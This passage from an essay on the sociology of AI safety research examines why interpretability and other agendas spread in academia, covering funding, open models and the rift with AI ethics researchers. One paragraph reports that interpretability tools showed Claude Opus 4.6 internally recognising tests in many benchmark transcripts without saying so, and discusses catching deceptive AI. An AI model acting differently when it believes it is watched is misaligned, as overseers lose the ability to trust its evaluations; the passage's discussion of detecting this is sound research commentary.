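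Four agendas are too few for a statistical test, and these are not a random sample. They do show that an agenda could have joint papers without becoming popular, and that academics could take one up without them. Ties with universities could still help an agenda that has other advantages.

One such advantage is fit with the work academics already do. Machine learning researchers know how to train a probe or compare two methods on a standard set of questions, and reviewers know how to judge the result. Adversarial robustness, the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, was already an established academic subject. Agent foundations required machine learning researchers to learn logic and decision theory first, and then to accept that the problems mattered. Burns's experiment turned a thought experiment about a diamond into an ordinary machine learning paper, which suggests that fit depends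 partly on how a problem is presented.

Open models are another. Anyone can download GPT-2 and study its internal workings, and the UCLA study was possible because the developers of the model it examined had released copies from 154 stages of training. Academics usually cannot study the internal workings of the best commercial models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced systems, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

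Low computing requirements probably helped as well. Many interpretability experiments are small enough for students to run, as the goal misgeneralization experiments were. But agent foundations needs hardly any computing and still attracted few people, so computing requirements seem to matter mainly for experimental topics.

### The quarrel over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through its individual parts. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and, in words that Transformer quotes, attributed its popularity to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks has a stake in the question, because he promotes a rival approach that studies broad patterns in a model's activity, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists him as an adviser to xAI,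 a competitor of Anthropic.

The conference data do not support a simple version of this charge. Even if all 120 papers that thanked Open Philanthropy had been about interpretability, they would make up only 18% of the 657 papers on that topic, and Anthropic's 51 would make up 8%. A separate tally of grants up to mid-2026 found only about $1 million earmarked for interpretability, whereas Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $6.9 million between 2016 and 2019. That tally understates the funding, since Redwood, MATS and others also paid for interpretability research out of general grants. Still, most academics who write about interpretability do not appear to be paid by Anthropic or its allies.

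Influence can also be less direct. Anthropic publishes a lot of interpretability research and has released tools for tracing circuits, and Google DeepMind has released ready-made components for analysing its open models. These save academics a good deal of work. Grants can also pay for fellowships, whose alumni then bring the topic into doctoral programs. A few well-placed people can affect several agendas at once, such as Open Philanthropy's four advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI. Olah went on to lead interpretability research at Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, Christiano founded ARC, and Steinhardt co-wrote both the GPT-2 paper and the one on latent knowledge. This fits Hendrycks's suspicion, but also the possibility that the advisers were simply good at spotting promising research.

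Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a more mundane explanation in a 2024 paper. They wrote that the demand for advisers had drawn some academics in language processing toward mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." On this account, students did much to spread the topic, and professors followed. Plenty of students were interested, as applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

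Other researchers in language processing complain that the newcomers ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods. The 657 papers show that interpretability researchers submit to mainstream venues, but those are machine learning conferences, so the figure does not refute the complaint. Where the complaint is justified, it also weakens the case for treating a place at a prestigious conference as proof of full acceptance by academics.

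Defenders of interpretability have mostly replied by arguing that it is useful. In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued that people need to look inside AI models because they cannot otherwise be sure what the models are planning, and he compared the goal to a medical scan. This is a serious argument, though Amodei is the kind of company leader Hendrycks had in mind. Anthropic has since offered some practical evidence. It examined Claude Opus 4.6 with a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. The results indicated that the model thought it was being tested in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, depending on the test, and in under 1% of real conversations. A model might not mention this in its answers, so someone reading only the answers could miss it.

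Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has conceded part of the criticism. In 2025 it reported disappointing results from a popular technique and made that technique a lower priority. Later that year the team shifted from trying to explain whole models to working on problems where it could check whether interpretability beat simpler methods. Nanda thinks interpretability will not reliably catch a deceptive AI by itself but is worth having alongside other safeguards.

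Both sides could be partly right, since a topic can become popular because of fashion and money and still be useful. Funders' tastes are also changing. In 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised Resolution up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution emphasizes theory, and its interests include agent foundations and singular learning theory. If funders largely determine what academics study, theoretical papers should become much more common at the main conferences over the next few years. This would be an imperfect test, because Resolution plans to do most of the research itself.

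### Safety and ethics researchers

Academic acceptance has also been uneven among people who study AI's harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find papers on safety topics, such as deceptive models, and ethics topics, such as bias and accountability. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. The figure would be about 50% if authors in groups of these sizes chose collaborators at random.

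The divide is less absolute than this suggests, because 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a small elite connects the communities, with the best-connected 5% of authors lying on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. Better evidence of the divide is that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

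The nonprofits' topics may therefore have become normal machine learning research without gaining the support of many specialists in fairness and accountability. Some of those specialists think that worrying about human extinction takes money and attention away from people AI already harms, and a joint paper with a machine learning professor would do little to change their minds.
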